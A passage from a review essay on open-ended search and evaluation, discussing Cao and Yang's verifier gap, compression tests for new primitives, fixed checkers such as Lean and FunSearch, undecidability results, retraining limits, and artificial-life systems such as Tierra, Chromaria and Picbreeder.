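Cao and Yang support the first step with historical examples. Negative numbers gave meaning to subtractions that previously had no answer, and the idea of an economy made production and exchange measurable. They also imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never seen mathematics. They say that no current system would form the concept of number from such scenes and keep it for later use, but they report no experiment testing this.

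The bit illustrates the second step. Nobody could ask how many bits per second a telephone line carries until somebody had defined the bit. An evaluator that scores concepts by the questions people can already ask would give the bit no credit for making this question possible.

The fourth step goes further than the other three justify. Cao and Yang write, more carefully, that a fixed evaluator often cannot reliably estimate a primitive's *full* value. An evaluator can underrate a concept and still keep it. Negative numbers helped with equations that people were already trying to solve, so an evaluator that scored concepts only on those equations would have kept negative numbers while missing most of their later uses. If an evaluator keeps the 100 concepts it ranks as most useful out of 1,000, it keeps the one in 60th place, even if later uses would have put it first, but loses the one in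 300th place.

So the argument applies to primitives whose early uses are too slight for them to be kept. It's hard to say how common these are, because Cao and Yang's examples, such as entropy, the gene and the algorithm, are all concepts that people kept, and the ones people dropped have mostly left no record.

### A slow standard and a missing one

A standard may be slow to apply, as with a drug candidate, or may not exist yet, as with the concept of entropy. Cao and Yang describe the slow case as a problem of assigning credit over a long period. Faster laboratories would reduce this problem, as would a good early predictor. For example, a company with records of 1,000 earlier drugs could train a model to predict the final result from the first week's measurements.

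When the standard is missing, a company can't train a predictor because nobody has defined the outcomes it should predict, and a faster laboratory has nothing to test. Cao and Yang count both slow testing and a missing standard as forms of the verifier gap, but their case against fixed criteria depends on the missing standard.

A single idea can raise both. Suppose a doctor invents a new measure of heart rhythm. Finding out whether it predicts heart attacks would take a long time, but the standard is clear. We can't use the present classification of heart disease to determine whether the measure will lead other researchers to a new one.

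People can't foresee such things either. Their advantage is that they can return to an old concept and judge it by a new standard, if somebody has kept the concept. This suggests that an open-ended system must be able to keep a concept and judge it again, but it doesn't settle whether the second judgement needs a new criterion or only the old one applied to new tasks.

### A test for a useful primitive

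In mathematics, a new definition usually adds nothing that a much longer statement couldn't express. Its benefit is that it makes solutions short enough to find. Cao and Yang turn this into a test. Let $\mathcal L$ be the present language and $\mathcal L'$ the same language with the primitive $\pi$ added. $L_{\mathcal L}(\pi)$ is the cost of describing the primitive, and $L^B_{\mathcal L}(f)$ is again the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a search can find within budget $B$. For a family of tasks $F$, the first condition is amortised compression:

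$$L_{\mathcal L}(\pi)+\sum_{f\in F}L^{B}_{\mathcal L'}(f)<\sum_{f\in F}L^{B}_{\mathcal L}(f).$$

The primitive must shorten descriptions across the whole family by more in total than the length of its own description, which excludes a name invented for a single case. It must also meet a second condition, feasibility extension, by making some unsolvable tasks in $F$ solvable, as the ability to open doors does in the maze.

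Suppose a primitive takes 12 bits to encode and shortens the solution of each task from 20 bits to 14. Over five tasks, the total falls from 100 bits to $12+5\times14=82$, so the primitive meets the first condition. Over two tasks, the total is 40 bits with or without it, so the primitive doesn't meet the condition, which requires a saving.

The two conditions don't work together as written. A task without a findable solution counts as infinitely long, so any primitive that meets the second condition makes the right-hand side of the first infinite.

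| Tasks in the family | Total before | Total after, with the primitive | First condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 20 bits | 40 | 12 + 28 = 40 | Not met |
| Five of 20 bits | 100 | 12 + 70 = 82 | Met |
| The same five, and one that becomes solvable in 30 bits | Infinite | 12 + 70 + 30 = 112 | Met, at any finite cost |
| The same six, and one that stays unsolvable | Infinite | Infinite | Not met, whatever the saving |

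The primitive in the third row could take up a million bits and still pass. In the last row, a single hard task is enough to rule out every possible primitive.

The obvious repair is to include only previously solvable tasks in the sum. The first condition then measures savings again, but it rejects a primitive that makes a hundred new tasks solvable without shortening the solutions to any old ones, and such primitives matter most to the argument. Another repair would count each unsolved task as, say, 1,000 bits. Somebody would have to choose that number, and it would determine how much solving new tasks is worth compared with shortening the solutions to old ones.

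New primitives can also make old tasks harder. Suppose a search tries every program of six symbols. Adding an eleventh symbol to a set of ten raises the number of such programs from 1 million to about 1.77 million. A budget of 1.5 million attempts would no longer cover them all, so the search may miss a solution it used to find. Even in the repaired test, losing one task this way makes the total infinite and rules the primitive out.

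A deeper difficulty is that somebody has to supply the family of tasks, $F$. The 12-bit primitive fails if the family contains two tasks and meets the first condition if it contains five. If nobody can yet state three of those five, the test rejects the primitive for the same reason that a fixed evaluator would. DreamCoder, a program-writing system that Cao and Yang discuss, shows both the value of the idea and its limits. It turns recurring fragments of its solutions into reusable functions that help with later tasks, but people provide the range of tasks and the test of success.

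### Discoveries under fixed checkers

Systems that use fixed evaluators have not run out of discoveries, which suggests that such evaluators may not be a severe limit. FunSearch, which has a language model write programs and an automatic evaluator score them, has found useful mathematical constructions. AlphaEvolve extends the method to a wider range of algorithms. Cao and Yang accept that these discoveries are real, and add that progress has been fastest where checking is automatic and takes few resources.

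The largest recent example is the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Most came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians had not confirmed the headline claims and that the advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them.

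Errors appeared within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean, the proof-checking program. *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), from the small French site Actu Alt Plus, counts 162 verified manuscripts out of 722, or 22%. The figures may describe the same work, since 42% of 372 families is about 156, close to 162. Either way, most of the collection still depended on ordinary written proofs that specialists had hardly begun to read.

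Even if many of those proofs fail, a fixed checker has left room for a lot of discovery. But these systems have mostly answered questions that people had already asked. Gangloff makes this point about two other results from 2026, writing that models produced them within a "relatively fixed conceptual framework". In one, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In the other, Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. It's too early to know whether any of the 722 manuscripts contains a definition that other mathematicians will adopt.

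Lean also gives a reason to doubt the third step of the argument. A mathematician who needs a concept that Lean's library lacks can define it from existing ones, and the checker can then verify proofs that use it without any change to its rules. A fixed evaluator can therefore handle new vocabulary, at least when people define it in terms the evaluator already accepts.

But Lean only checks whether a proof is valid. It accepts a definition of prime numbers as readily as a definition of numbers whose digits add up to 17, so deciding which of the two deserves a theory takes another criterion. OpenAI also had to make such a decision, and International Business Times describes the 722 manuscripts as the results the company judged significant enough to publish. In mathematics, then, the fixed checker settles correctness, while people still decide what matters and can change their minds. The record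 of fixed checkers is therefore weaker evidence against Cao and Yang than it first appears, because these systems never had to rely on a fixed criterion for value.

### Whether one general criterion could be enough

A criterion might be general enough that it never needs to change. One candidate is Schmidhuber's compression progress, which rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of what it has observed. Cao and Yang think it comes closer than other existing theories to valuing new representations. But they object that it measures progress against the agent's current experience and its current idea of what can be compressed, so it can't reward a concept for being useful in tasks the agent hasn't met yet.

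However, the same rule for scoring concepts can give a different result later if the data change. Suppose a program that records river levels invents the concept "day of the week". The concept takes 40 bits to describe and saves none, because river levels don't depend on the day of the week. A year later, somebody connects the program to a road-traffic counter, and the concept saves five bits a day. After eight days it has saved as many bits as it took to describe, and from the ninth day there is a net saving.

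For this to work, the program must keep the concept through the year in which, under its own scoring rule, the concept wastes 40 bits. A program that invents 1,000 concepts a day and keeps them all would have 365,000 by the end of the year, and each one added to the working vocabulary slows the search. Storing them elsewhere and retesting them also takes a lot of computing resources, as it does with unsolved tasks. A fixed scoring rule therefore needs a second rule for what to keep in the meantime.

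Cao and Yang's own position is closer to this than their argument suggests. One of their remedies is a store of invented primitives, and they would use the two conditions of their test to decide which primitives to keep. Those conditions are also a fixed rule that people apply to a changing set of tasks. Natural selection may be another case in which new kinds of thing keep appearing without anyone revising a standard.

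A criterion can also be too general to be useful. "Keep whatever turns out to matter" will never need revising, but a program can't use it to decide what to keep. Compression progress does give a program a way to choose, although it sometimes ranks a wallpaper pattern above the law of gravity.

Waiting seems to matter less for theorems, where Gangloff found that later use added little. On balance, Cao and Yang have a good case against an evaluator that judges each primitive only once, using a fixed list of tasks. Their case is much weaker against a fixed rule that a system reapplies as its tasks change. How much a search loses in either case is an empirical question. Cao and Yang describe their framework as mainly conceptual and ask for controlled experiments.

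### An undecidability theorem

Some mathematical results seem to offer firmer support for the idea that fixed rules limit open-endedness. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, studied systems that change over time according to a rule that a computer could follow. The system has a state $M_t$ at time $t$, and its environment is $E(t)$. It counts as adapted at that time if

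$$K(E(t)\mid M_t)\le\epsilon,$$

where $K(x\mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ from $y$. In other words, a program of at most $\epsilon$ bits can work out the environment from the state. An organism whose genes, read by a short set of rules, give the location of its food would qualify. The system may be adapted at some times and not at others, and $\delta_1,\delta_2,\dots$ are times at which it is.

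Hernández-Orozco and colleagues first define open-ended evolution as complexity that keeps reaching new heights. But a program that prints 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on would meet this definition, because some large numbers have no short description. They therefore define a strong version, in which complexity must keep growing without falling back significantly. They also use measures of complexity that count random objects as simple. One such measure is sophistication. A short description of an object is split into a program that captures the object's structure and the remaining data, which has no structure. The object's sophistication is the length of the program.

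They prove that if the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution by such a measure, no program can compute the sequence of adaptation times. Suppose, for contradiction, that a program could compute $\delta_i$ from $i$. Then the program and $i$ would together describe $\delta_i$. The program has a fixed length, so any further structure would have to come from $i$. For infinitely many values of $i$, $i$ is random and has almost no structure. A separate theorem shows that the complexity of a state closely follows the complexity of the time when it occurs. The adapted states would therefore keep falling back to low complexity, which cannot happen under strong open-ended evolution.

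The theorem implies that no fixed program can correctly tell whether each state of a strongly open-ended system is adapted to its environment, although no evaluator selects or discards anything in the model itself. With such a program, one could run the system, apply the program at every step and list the adaptation times in order, which the theorem rules out.

The same reasoning rules out an evaluator that rewrites itself according to a program. The evaluator and the procedure that rewrites it form one larger program, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a self-revising evaluator to a fixed one. An evaluator that draws on outside information, such as human judgement or laboratory results, may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but then the theorem is no evidence of how well it would perform.

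The result also concerns infinitely many adaptations in a deterministic system with unlimited room for new states. A program could still recognise any finite number of those adaptations. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove the theorem for three measures of complexity and conjecture that it holds for other suitable ones, though they acknowledge that a known algorithm appears to contradict the conjecture. Their only example of strong open-ended evolution is a system that no computer could run, because each step requires knowing which programs eventually stop. They have found a condition that a strongly open-ended system must meet, but they have not shown that it constrains practical systems.

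### What retraining cannot reach

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, study a loop closer to current practice. A model generates candidates, a verifier accepts some of them, and the model trains on what it has accepted. Let $\mathcal K$ be the set of valid artifacts and $Q_t$ the probabilities with which the model generates each candidate in round $t$. The support of $Q_t$ is the set of candidates whose probability is above zero. If retraining never adds anything to the support, then

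$$\mathcal K^{+}_{\infty}\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(Q_0)\cap\mathcal K,$$

where $\mathcal K^{+}_{\infty}$ is everything valid that the loop ever discovers. The proof is short. A candidate with zero probability at the start keeps zero probability, so the model never generates it and the verifier never gets to judge it.

This is a limit on the generator. It would hold even with a perfect verifier, and the set of valid artifacts stays fixed throughout. Cao and Yang are right to relate it to the difficulty of inventing new primitives, because it gives some support to the first of the four steps in their argument and none to the others.

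Even there, the theorem limits language models less than it appears to. A language model usually gives every string of text some tiny probability, so its literal support excludes almost nothing. Avestimehr and colleagues say the relevant limit for such models is effective support, meaning whatever the model has a realistic chance of generating within its computing budget. But retraining can enlarge effective support without breaking the theorem's assumption. If training on easier proofs raises the probability of a hard one from one in a trillion to one in a million, a billion attempts would produce it 1,000 times on average instead of 0.001 times.

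Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to small programming problems, using an exact checker. With eight attempts per problem, the trained model solved more problems than the original. With 64 attempts, the original solved more in all four training runs. Training apparently made the model better at producing solutions it could already find, without expanding the range of problems it could solve. The experiment covers only one small model in one narrow domain, but checker errors can't explain the result.

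Avestimehr and colleagues also show that if retraining keeps favouring accepted artifacts, the probability of an undiscovered one can shrink exponentially relative to theirs, so the model may never find an artifact it could have found at the start. Tying each update to the original model's probabilities prevents this, but each new discovery still takes more attempts if the remaining artifacts are increasingly rare. Under one plausible pattern of rarity, the number of attempts needed for $D$ discoveries grows as $D^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1. If $\alpha$ is 2, ten times as many discoveries take a hundred times as many attempts. A slowdown alone is therefore poor evidence that a search's criteria are limiting it.

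One of their results concerns evaluators. Suppose a verifier accepts every valid candidate and 1% of invalid ones, and half of all candidates are invalid. Early on, 10% of candidates are new and valid, so 1,000 candidates yield about 100 discoveries and five errors. Later, when only 0.1% are new and valid, 1,000 candidates yield about one discovery and five errors. The verifier's error rate is the same, but errors now outnumber discoveries because the easy discoveries have run out. If the model trains on what the verifier accepts, it may also learn to repeat the errors.

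Such a verifier has to become more accurate, but its criterion for validity can stay the same. Lean avoids the problem by accepting no false proofs of the statements it checks. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out conceptual reframing and new measurements, so it can't show whether a fixed criterion would discard a valuable new concept.

Replacing an outside checker with the model's own judgement also has a drawback. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning (2026)* compared models that learned from their own checking with models that learned from correct answers or human labels. The self-checking models still performed worse, and the gap was wider on open-ended problems, where they had trouble telling plausible but flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. The paper attributes this to errors in the models' checking, which is limited by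 the underlying model's abilities. Open-ended problems also most often lack outside standards, so a system would have to rely most on its own judgement where that judgement is least reliable.

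## Selection without a stated criterion

Biological evolution produced the variety of life on Earth without anyone judging organisms by their novelty or interestingness. Only organisms that survived long enough to reproduce left descendants. Perhaps an artificial search doesn't need a criterion for novelty or interestingness either.

A theoretical reason to avoid ranking organisms by a score is that it may discard stepping stones. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, therefore prefer a minimal criterion, which an organism can meet without being better than the others. In nature the criterion is roughly that an organism builds a copy of itself, and Soros and Stanley treat fitness as a by-product of it.

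Organisms also create new ways for others to meet this criterion. Giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before there were trees to feed on. Trees made a new way of life possible without anyone having to revise the criterion.

### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist, built Tierra, one of the first artificial worlds of this kind, in the early 1990s. Its organisms were short computer programs that shared one memory and competed for processor time. Ray wrote a single ancestor of 80 instructions, which copied itself into free memory, and random errors altered some copies. Tierra did not score programs on what they did. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors went sooner.

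Parasites soon evolved. Some were only 45 instructions long and had no copying code of their own, so they ran a neighbour's. Programs that resisted them evolved next. An evaluator that kept only programs able to copy themselves unaided would have deleted every parasite, leaving none for other programs to resist.

Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, gives programs more processor time if they can perform certain computations, so its designers again decide what to reward.

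### Chromaria

Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions that they believe any open-ended evolution must meet:

1. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. The way the system represents individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

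Hughes and colleagues see a parallel with their own definition, in which learnability generalises the first condition and novelty resembles the second and fourth.

To test the conditions, Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a flat white world with coloured borders. Its creatures are coloured shapes that start at the centre, and each has one chance to plant itself. A neural network steers the creature using a compass and a view of the ground just ahead. Planting succeeds if the creature's colours roughly match the ground in view. Every creature that succeeds gets a turn to reproduce, and its body stays where it planted for the rest of the run. Later creatures can plant on its body if their colours match, so each new colour gives others another place to plant.

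In the 2014 experiment, Soros and Stanley removed only the second condition, by making creatures unable to see one another. They ran ten normal worlds and ten altered ones for 50,000 reproductions each. The population spread and diversified in every normal world and in none of the altered ones. With one starting creature, positions varied 3.4 times as much in the normal worlds as in the altered ones, and with the other, 2.5 times as much. The design makes this result rather likely, since a creature that can't see the others has only the borders and the white background to match. The experiment gives little evidence about whether other worlds need the same condition.

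Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, tested the first condition. They varied how closely a creature had to match the ground, and in ten control runs they let every creature reproduce regardless of what it did. Each run lasted up to 350,000 reproductions. To measure variety, they divided the possible colours into 216 bins, then counted the bins the population filled over a whole run and the separate clusters those colours formed at any one time.

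| Minimal criterion | Bins filled, of 216 | Average number of clusters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (95% match) | 51 | 1.34 | Hardly any change |
| Moderate (87.5%) | 178.5 | 2.24 | Steady change |
| Forgiving (75%) | 216 | 8.59 | The widest range of behaviour |
| None | 216 | 12.16 | Chaos, then stagnation |

Without a criterion, all ten runs stagnated. The creatures lost the ability even to try to plant, and many crashed into walls. Soros and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion.

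The test was easier than its percentages suggest. The program sorts pixels into eight colours, works out each colour's share of the body and of the ground, and adds up the differences. The moderate setting's 87.5% match allows a total difference of just under 1 on a scale that supposedly runs to 8. But each set of shares adds up to 1, so the total difference can never exceed 2. If the program follows the published description, the moderate setting requires only that the body and the ground share more than half their colouring, the strict setting requires more than 80%, and the forgiving one accepts any overlap.

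The forgiving criterion therefore tested colour very weakly, yet those runs did not collapse. This may be mostly because their creatures still had to move for a while and then request to plant. The control runs dropped both requirements along with the colour test. The stagnation also partly reflects what remains visible, because only creatures that request to plant leave a body behind. Once none made that request, the world had to stop changing.

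### Mazes and solvers that test each other

Chromaria's designers wrote its test themselves, but in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017), a population of mazes and a population of neural networks test each other. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. Further successes bring no additional reward.

Suppose a mutation adds a wall to a maze, and only one of 100 solvers gets through the new maze. The maze still qualifies, because one success is enough. That solver's descendants may then get through a maze with a second added wall, which their ancestor could not have solved. A solver that can get through only the easiest maze also qualifies, so the search doesn't discard its line of descent.

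In a single run, Brant and Stanley obtained a wide range of maze layouts and successful routes through them. Wang and colleagues report that the mazes kept getting more complex, although the method used no archive or behaviour descriptor, and say this hints at open-endedness. Their own system, POET, added score thresholds and a novelty ranking to the idea.

This may be the best artificial example of selection without a stated preference for novelty. But the rule doesn't favour hard mazes over easy ones, so the growing complexity must come from somewhere else, probably from the mutations the designer allows. If the first mazes are simple and mutations can add walls, some mazes will become complicated just by accumulating changes, as long as solvers keep up.

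### An inherited sense of what is good

In these systems, survival selects bodies, programs or mazes, but it can also select the criterion an individual uses to learn. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. A person normally has to define the reward a learning program needs, but their agents inherited one.

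Each agent's genes specify two neural networks. The first evaluates the agent's situation and stays fixed for life. The second chooses actions and changes as the agent learns. If an action leads to a situation that the first network rates more highly than the previous one, the agent becomes more likely to repeat that action. Nothing in the agent checks whether the ratings are sensible. An agent that inherits a high rating for being close to a predator will learn to approach predators, and will probably die before it has offspring. Bad evaluation networks therefore tend to die out without anyone having to define a good one.

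Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together produced populations that survived to the end of the simulation more often than either did alone. When they continued one successful population far beyond the original time limit, it eventually died out. Selection had found an evaluation function that worked for a long time but was not guaranteed to work under later conditions. Because the comparison measured survival, it provides good evidence that selection can supply a usable criterion for learning, but no evidence that such a criterion leads to endless novelty.

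### What the designer still decides

Critics can reply that all these systems still have a criterion, which the designer has moved into the rules of the world. Ray chose Tierra's instructions, its error rate and the order in which it deleted programs. In Chromaria, changing one threshold turned an almost static world into one that filled every colour bin. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) lists five requirements, including a medium that permits enough variety. In an artificial world, the designer has to supply that medium.

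Soros and Stanley also influenced where evolution in Chromaria began. A world with a minimal criterion needs a first creature that already meets it, since otherwise nothing could reproduce. Before the open-ended phase started, they bred the first body shapes by choosing among variants according to their own taste. They then applied a stated criterion, using novelty search to find a neural network that could plant each shape.

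A defender can answer that such rules take much less foresight than a ranking. Ray didn't need to imagine parasites for them to appear. Evolution may also take over part of the designer's job. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) credits Pattee and Sayama with the view that organisms can create their own mechanisms, such as language, for making later evolution more open-ended.

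This answer is fair for a single world, but researchers rarely build just one. They try different rules, drop the worlds where little happens and publish the promising ones. In doing so, they select worlds by their own idea of what is interesting, even if the worlds themselves contain no criterion for novelty. Programs have begun to do this too. ASAL used a foundation model to score simulated worlds, and *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) searches a family of artificial worlds for diverse ecosystems.

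Nobody chose Earth's physics in this way. But we don't know how many planets had life that never got beyond single cells, and no observers would have evolved there to report it. Evolution on Earth shows that selection by survival can produce endless variety, but not how often a world with such selection will do so, which is what someone building an artificial world needs to know.

### Recognising the result

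Even if the right world needed no evaluator, somebody would still have to recognise it. The best-known test is the set of evolutionary activity statistics that Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed in 1998. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes three quantities. Diversity is the number of species, or other components, in the system. New activity measures the arrival of components that establish themselves. Mean cumulative activity adds up each component's population over its lifetime, subtracts the part expected without adaptation, and averages the result over all components.

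If a species has 50 members and lasts 100 time steps, it accumulates 5,000 units of activity. If a species would typically accumulate 1,000 by luck alone, the other 4,000 count as evidence of adaptation. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) classifies a system's evolution as unbounded if new activity stays positive and either diversity or mean cumulative activity grows without limit. In practice, researchers have to judge this from a finite record.

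Bedau applied the statistics to several artificial worlds, including Tierra, and to the fossil record since the Cambrian. Only the fossil record counted as unbounded. Geb, an artificial world where organisms with neural networks live on a two-dimensional grid, later passed the test. Soros and Stanley wrote in 2014 that it was the only artificial world to have done so, and that nobody claimed any existing system matched nature's inventiveness.

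Passing the test therefore seems to mean less than the word "unbounded" suggests. The statistics rest on the assumption that whatever persists is beneficial, which some researchers dispute. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* points out that they also can't distinguish new activity that builds on earlier achievements from activity that merely recombines them, although it still considers them the best test available. Someone also has to decide what counts as a component. Counting species may give a different result from counting genes in the same run, much as two descriptors can rank the same robots differently for novelty.

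Researchers have since added other measures, such as the MODES toolbox of 2019. In *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*, Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue that no such collection can be final. Every measure depends on a model of the system that defines what to count. An open-ended system will eventually do something outside the model, such as what Banzhaf and colleagues call innovation or emergence, and the measure will miss it. Stepney and Hickinbotham therefore recommend starting with general measures, writing more specific ones as innovations appear, and putting more effort into understanding the mechanisms behind them.

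In Tierra, a measure of program length would have recorded the first parasites only as unusually short programs. To identify them as parasites, a researcher would have had to measure whose instructions each program was running, and there was little reason to do that before parasites existed. Similarly, *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) observes that whenever researchers identify a requirement for open-endedness, later evidence forces them to refine it.

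This is the verifier gap again, but the evaluator's mistakes do less harm here because it is outside the search. A researcher who overlooks the parasites doesn't stop them from reproducing, and can analyse the record again with a better measure. An evaluator inside the loop might have deleted them. The difficulty of recognising open-endedness is therefore a weak objection to the claim that evolution can proceed without a criterion, though it is a much more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the results. A world like Tierra can fill its memory with programs that are good at surviving there, but a person who wants a useful algorithm or an interesting idea must still search through them by some other standard.

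### Picbreeder

On the website Picbreeder, people select images without writing down a criterion. Visitors see images drawn by small neural networks and click on the ones they like. The site then shows them mutated versions, and they choose again. They can publish a result for others to continue from. Visitors may choose for different reasons, such as looking for faces or liking a curve. In one well-known case, a picture of a car descends from an image of an alien's face.

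Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, simple drawings with nine genes, worked in a similar way. He started from a single point and reached an insect-like shape in 29 generations by repeatedly choosing among variants. *Evolutionary Computing* notes that a human is the only agent of selection in this program, unlike in natural evolution. *Creativity in Evolution* makes the same distinction when it limits its subject to systems that are inherently able to be creative and excludes those that depend on a human observer.

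Picbreeder's criteria are flexible because they are unstated. A visitor can recognise an image worth keeping that she would never have thought to ask for, and can change her mind at the next click. This also makes the criteria hard to study, because the site records what people chose but not why. Most importantly, people still supply the criteria. Picbreeder produces no new generation until somebody makes a choice, whereas Tierra's programs would go on reproducing if nobody looked at them.

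## What designers can hand over, and the regress of criteria

Most open-ended systems fall between Picbreeder, where people make every selection, and Tierra, where nobody does. Their designers set some criteria themselves and leave others to the program.

### Five things to hand over

Consider a program that composes tunes and keeps the good ones. Its designer could hand over any of five things:

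1. **A threshold.** The designer writes the scoring formula, and the program works out how high a tune must score, for example by keeping the top tenth of each batch.
2. **The descriptor.** The program works out which features of a tune, such as tempo or key, count when it measures novelty.
3. **The evaluator's content.** The program writes or learns the scoring formula.
4. **The rule for replacing evaluators.** The program determines when a new scoring formula should take over from the old one.
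5. **What that rule answers to.** Suppose a new formula takes over whenever it predicts listeners' ratings better than the old one. The program could switch from listeners' ratings to something else, such as how often other composers borrow from a tune.

Many existing systems hand over one of the first three. Enhanced POET's transfer test uses the current walker's recent results to set the score a new walker has to beat. AURORA learns its descriptor, and in OMNI-EPIC a language model writes a reward function for each task. But people wrote the procedures that produce these thresholds, descriptors and rewards, and the programs can't change those procedures. Only a few programs, including Eurisko and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, have gone further and revised the evaluators that guide their own search.

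Items lower on the list control those above them but don't always have larger effects. In Chromaria, for example, the results depended heavily on a single threshold, so a program that set its own threshold could change its results more than one that controlled a replacement rule it rarely used.

### Other ways to divide the work

*Beyond Fixed Representations* sorts systems into four levels of autonomy, based on whether a system can change the space it searches, can create and reuse new concepts, and controls its own evaluator.

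| Level | What the system does | Who supplies the evaluator | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Answers directly within a fixed space | People, with no automatic feedback loop | Ordinary chatbots |
| L1 | Generates, tests and improves candidates in a loop | People | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve |
| L2 | Also builds reusable abstractions, or searches over research plans | People, through benchmarks, simulations or stated objectives | DreamCoder, automated research systems |
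| L3 | Invents concepts and revises its own standards | The system | None so far |

The ladder combines inventing concepts and rewriting standards, which can happen separately. A program that rewrote its standards without inventing concepts would fit none of the four levels, although Cao and Yang also draw a chart with concepts on one axis and evaluators on the other. The ladder also doesn't separate a program that sets its own threshold from one that writes its own scoring formula, because people supply the overall standard in both cases.

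In 2006, Geraint Wiggins, who works on computational creativity (the study of programs that make art, music or ideas), proposed a different division between the rules that define which artifacts are possible, the strategy for searching among them, and the standards for evaluating them. The tune program's rules might allow only the 12 notes of the usual scale. If the program dropped that restriction, it could write new kinds of tune, but it might reject them all under its old scoring formula. Wiggins also pointed out that changing the rules is itself a search through possible sets of rules, so it requires its own evaluation.

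Creative autonomy, a related idea from computational creativity, concerns only evaluation. A program has it if it can judge a work without asking anyone, can change its standards without being told when or how, and does neither purely at random. A program that judges its tunes by a fixed formula meets the first condition but not the second. If it changed the formula by tossing coins, it would fail the third.

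These conditions don't require isolation. A program cut off from other opinions could only develop what was already implicit in its starting code, and its taste might drift so far from everyone else's that nobody would take it seriously. One proposal is a program that learns the tastes of several critics and gives more weight to those it favours. It must also maintain a certain level of pride in its past successes. If a favoured critic turns against the kind of tune the program is proudest of, the program can protect its pride by adding its own standard, under which those tunes are still good. The program then supplies some of the evaluator's content, but the designer has decided how much pride it must keep.

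Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, lists ten requirements for a creative machine, including the ability to redraw the limits of its own problem after seeing the consequences of its actions. Human values must also shape that process, and the machine must remain accountable to people. By this definition, a machine that had taken over all five items and no longer answered to anyone would not be genuinely creative, however original its work.

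### Searching for a reward

Ackley and Littman's simulated agents inherited the ratings they learned from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a general problem. They separate the reward an agent learns from during its life from the fitness function that judges the whole life afterwards. For an agent $A$, the optimal reward function is

$$r_A^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R_A}\ \mathbb E\big[F(h)\big],$$

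where $\mathcal R_A$ is the set of reward functions the agent could have, $h$ is the history of its life under reward $r$, and $F$ is the fitness function. The average is over the environments in which the agent might find itself. A designer who solves this problem no longer writes the reward but still has to write $F$.

Singh and colleagues tested whether fitness itself is the best reward, using an agent that lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the two corners change from one life to the next. The agent gains a point of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry, and eating relieves its hunger for one step. Drinking earns no fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

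The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more reward per step if it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best fitness-based one included such a penalty. An agent rewarded only for eating gets no immediate sign that a drink was worthwhile, and the penalty provides one. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because the agent didn't eat often enough when avoiding thirst was too rewarding.

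In a second experiment, the agent could find food only by opening boxes. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function still encouraged the agent to open boxes from the start, so it was ready when the food appeared. For the first half of its life, the agent appeared to be playing with empty boxes for no benefit. The researchers had selected its reward function because, over many simulated lives, agents with that function ate more in the second half. A criterion can therefore look like pure curiosity while a search is learning, even though it was chosen by a fixed standard that applies later.

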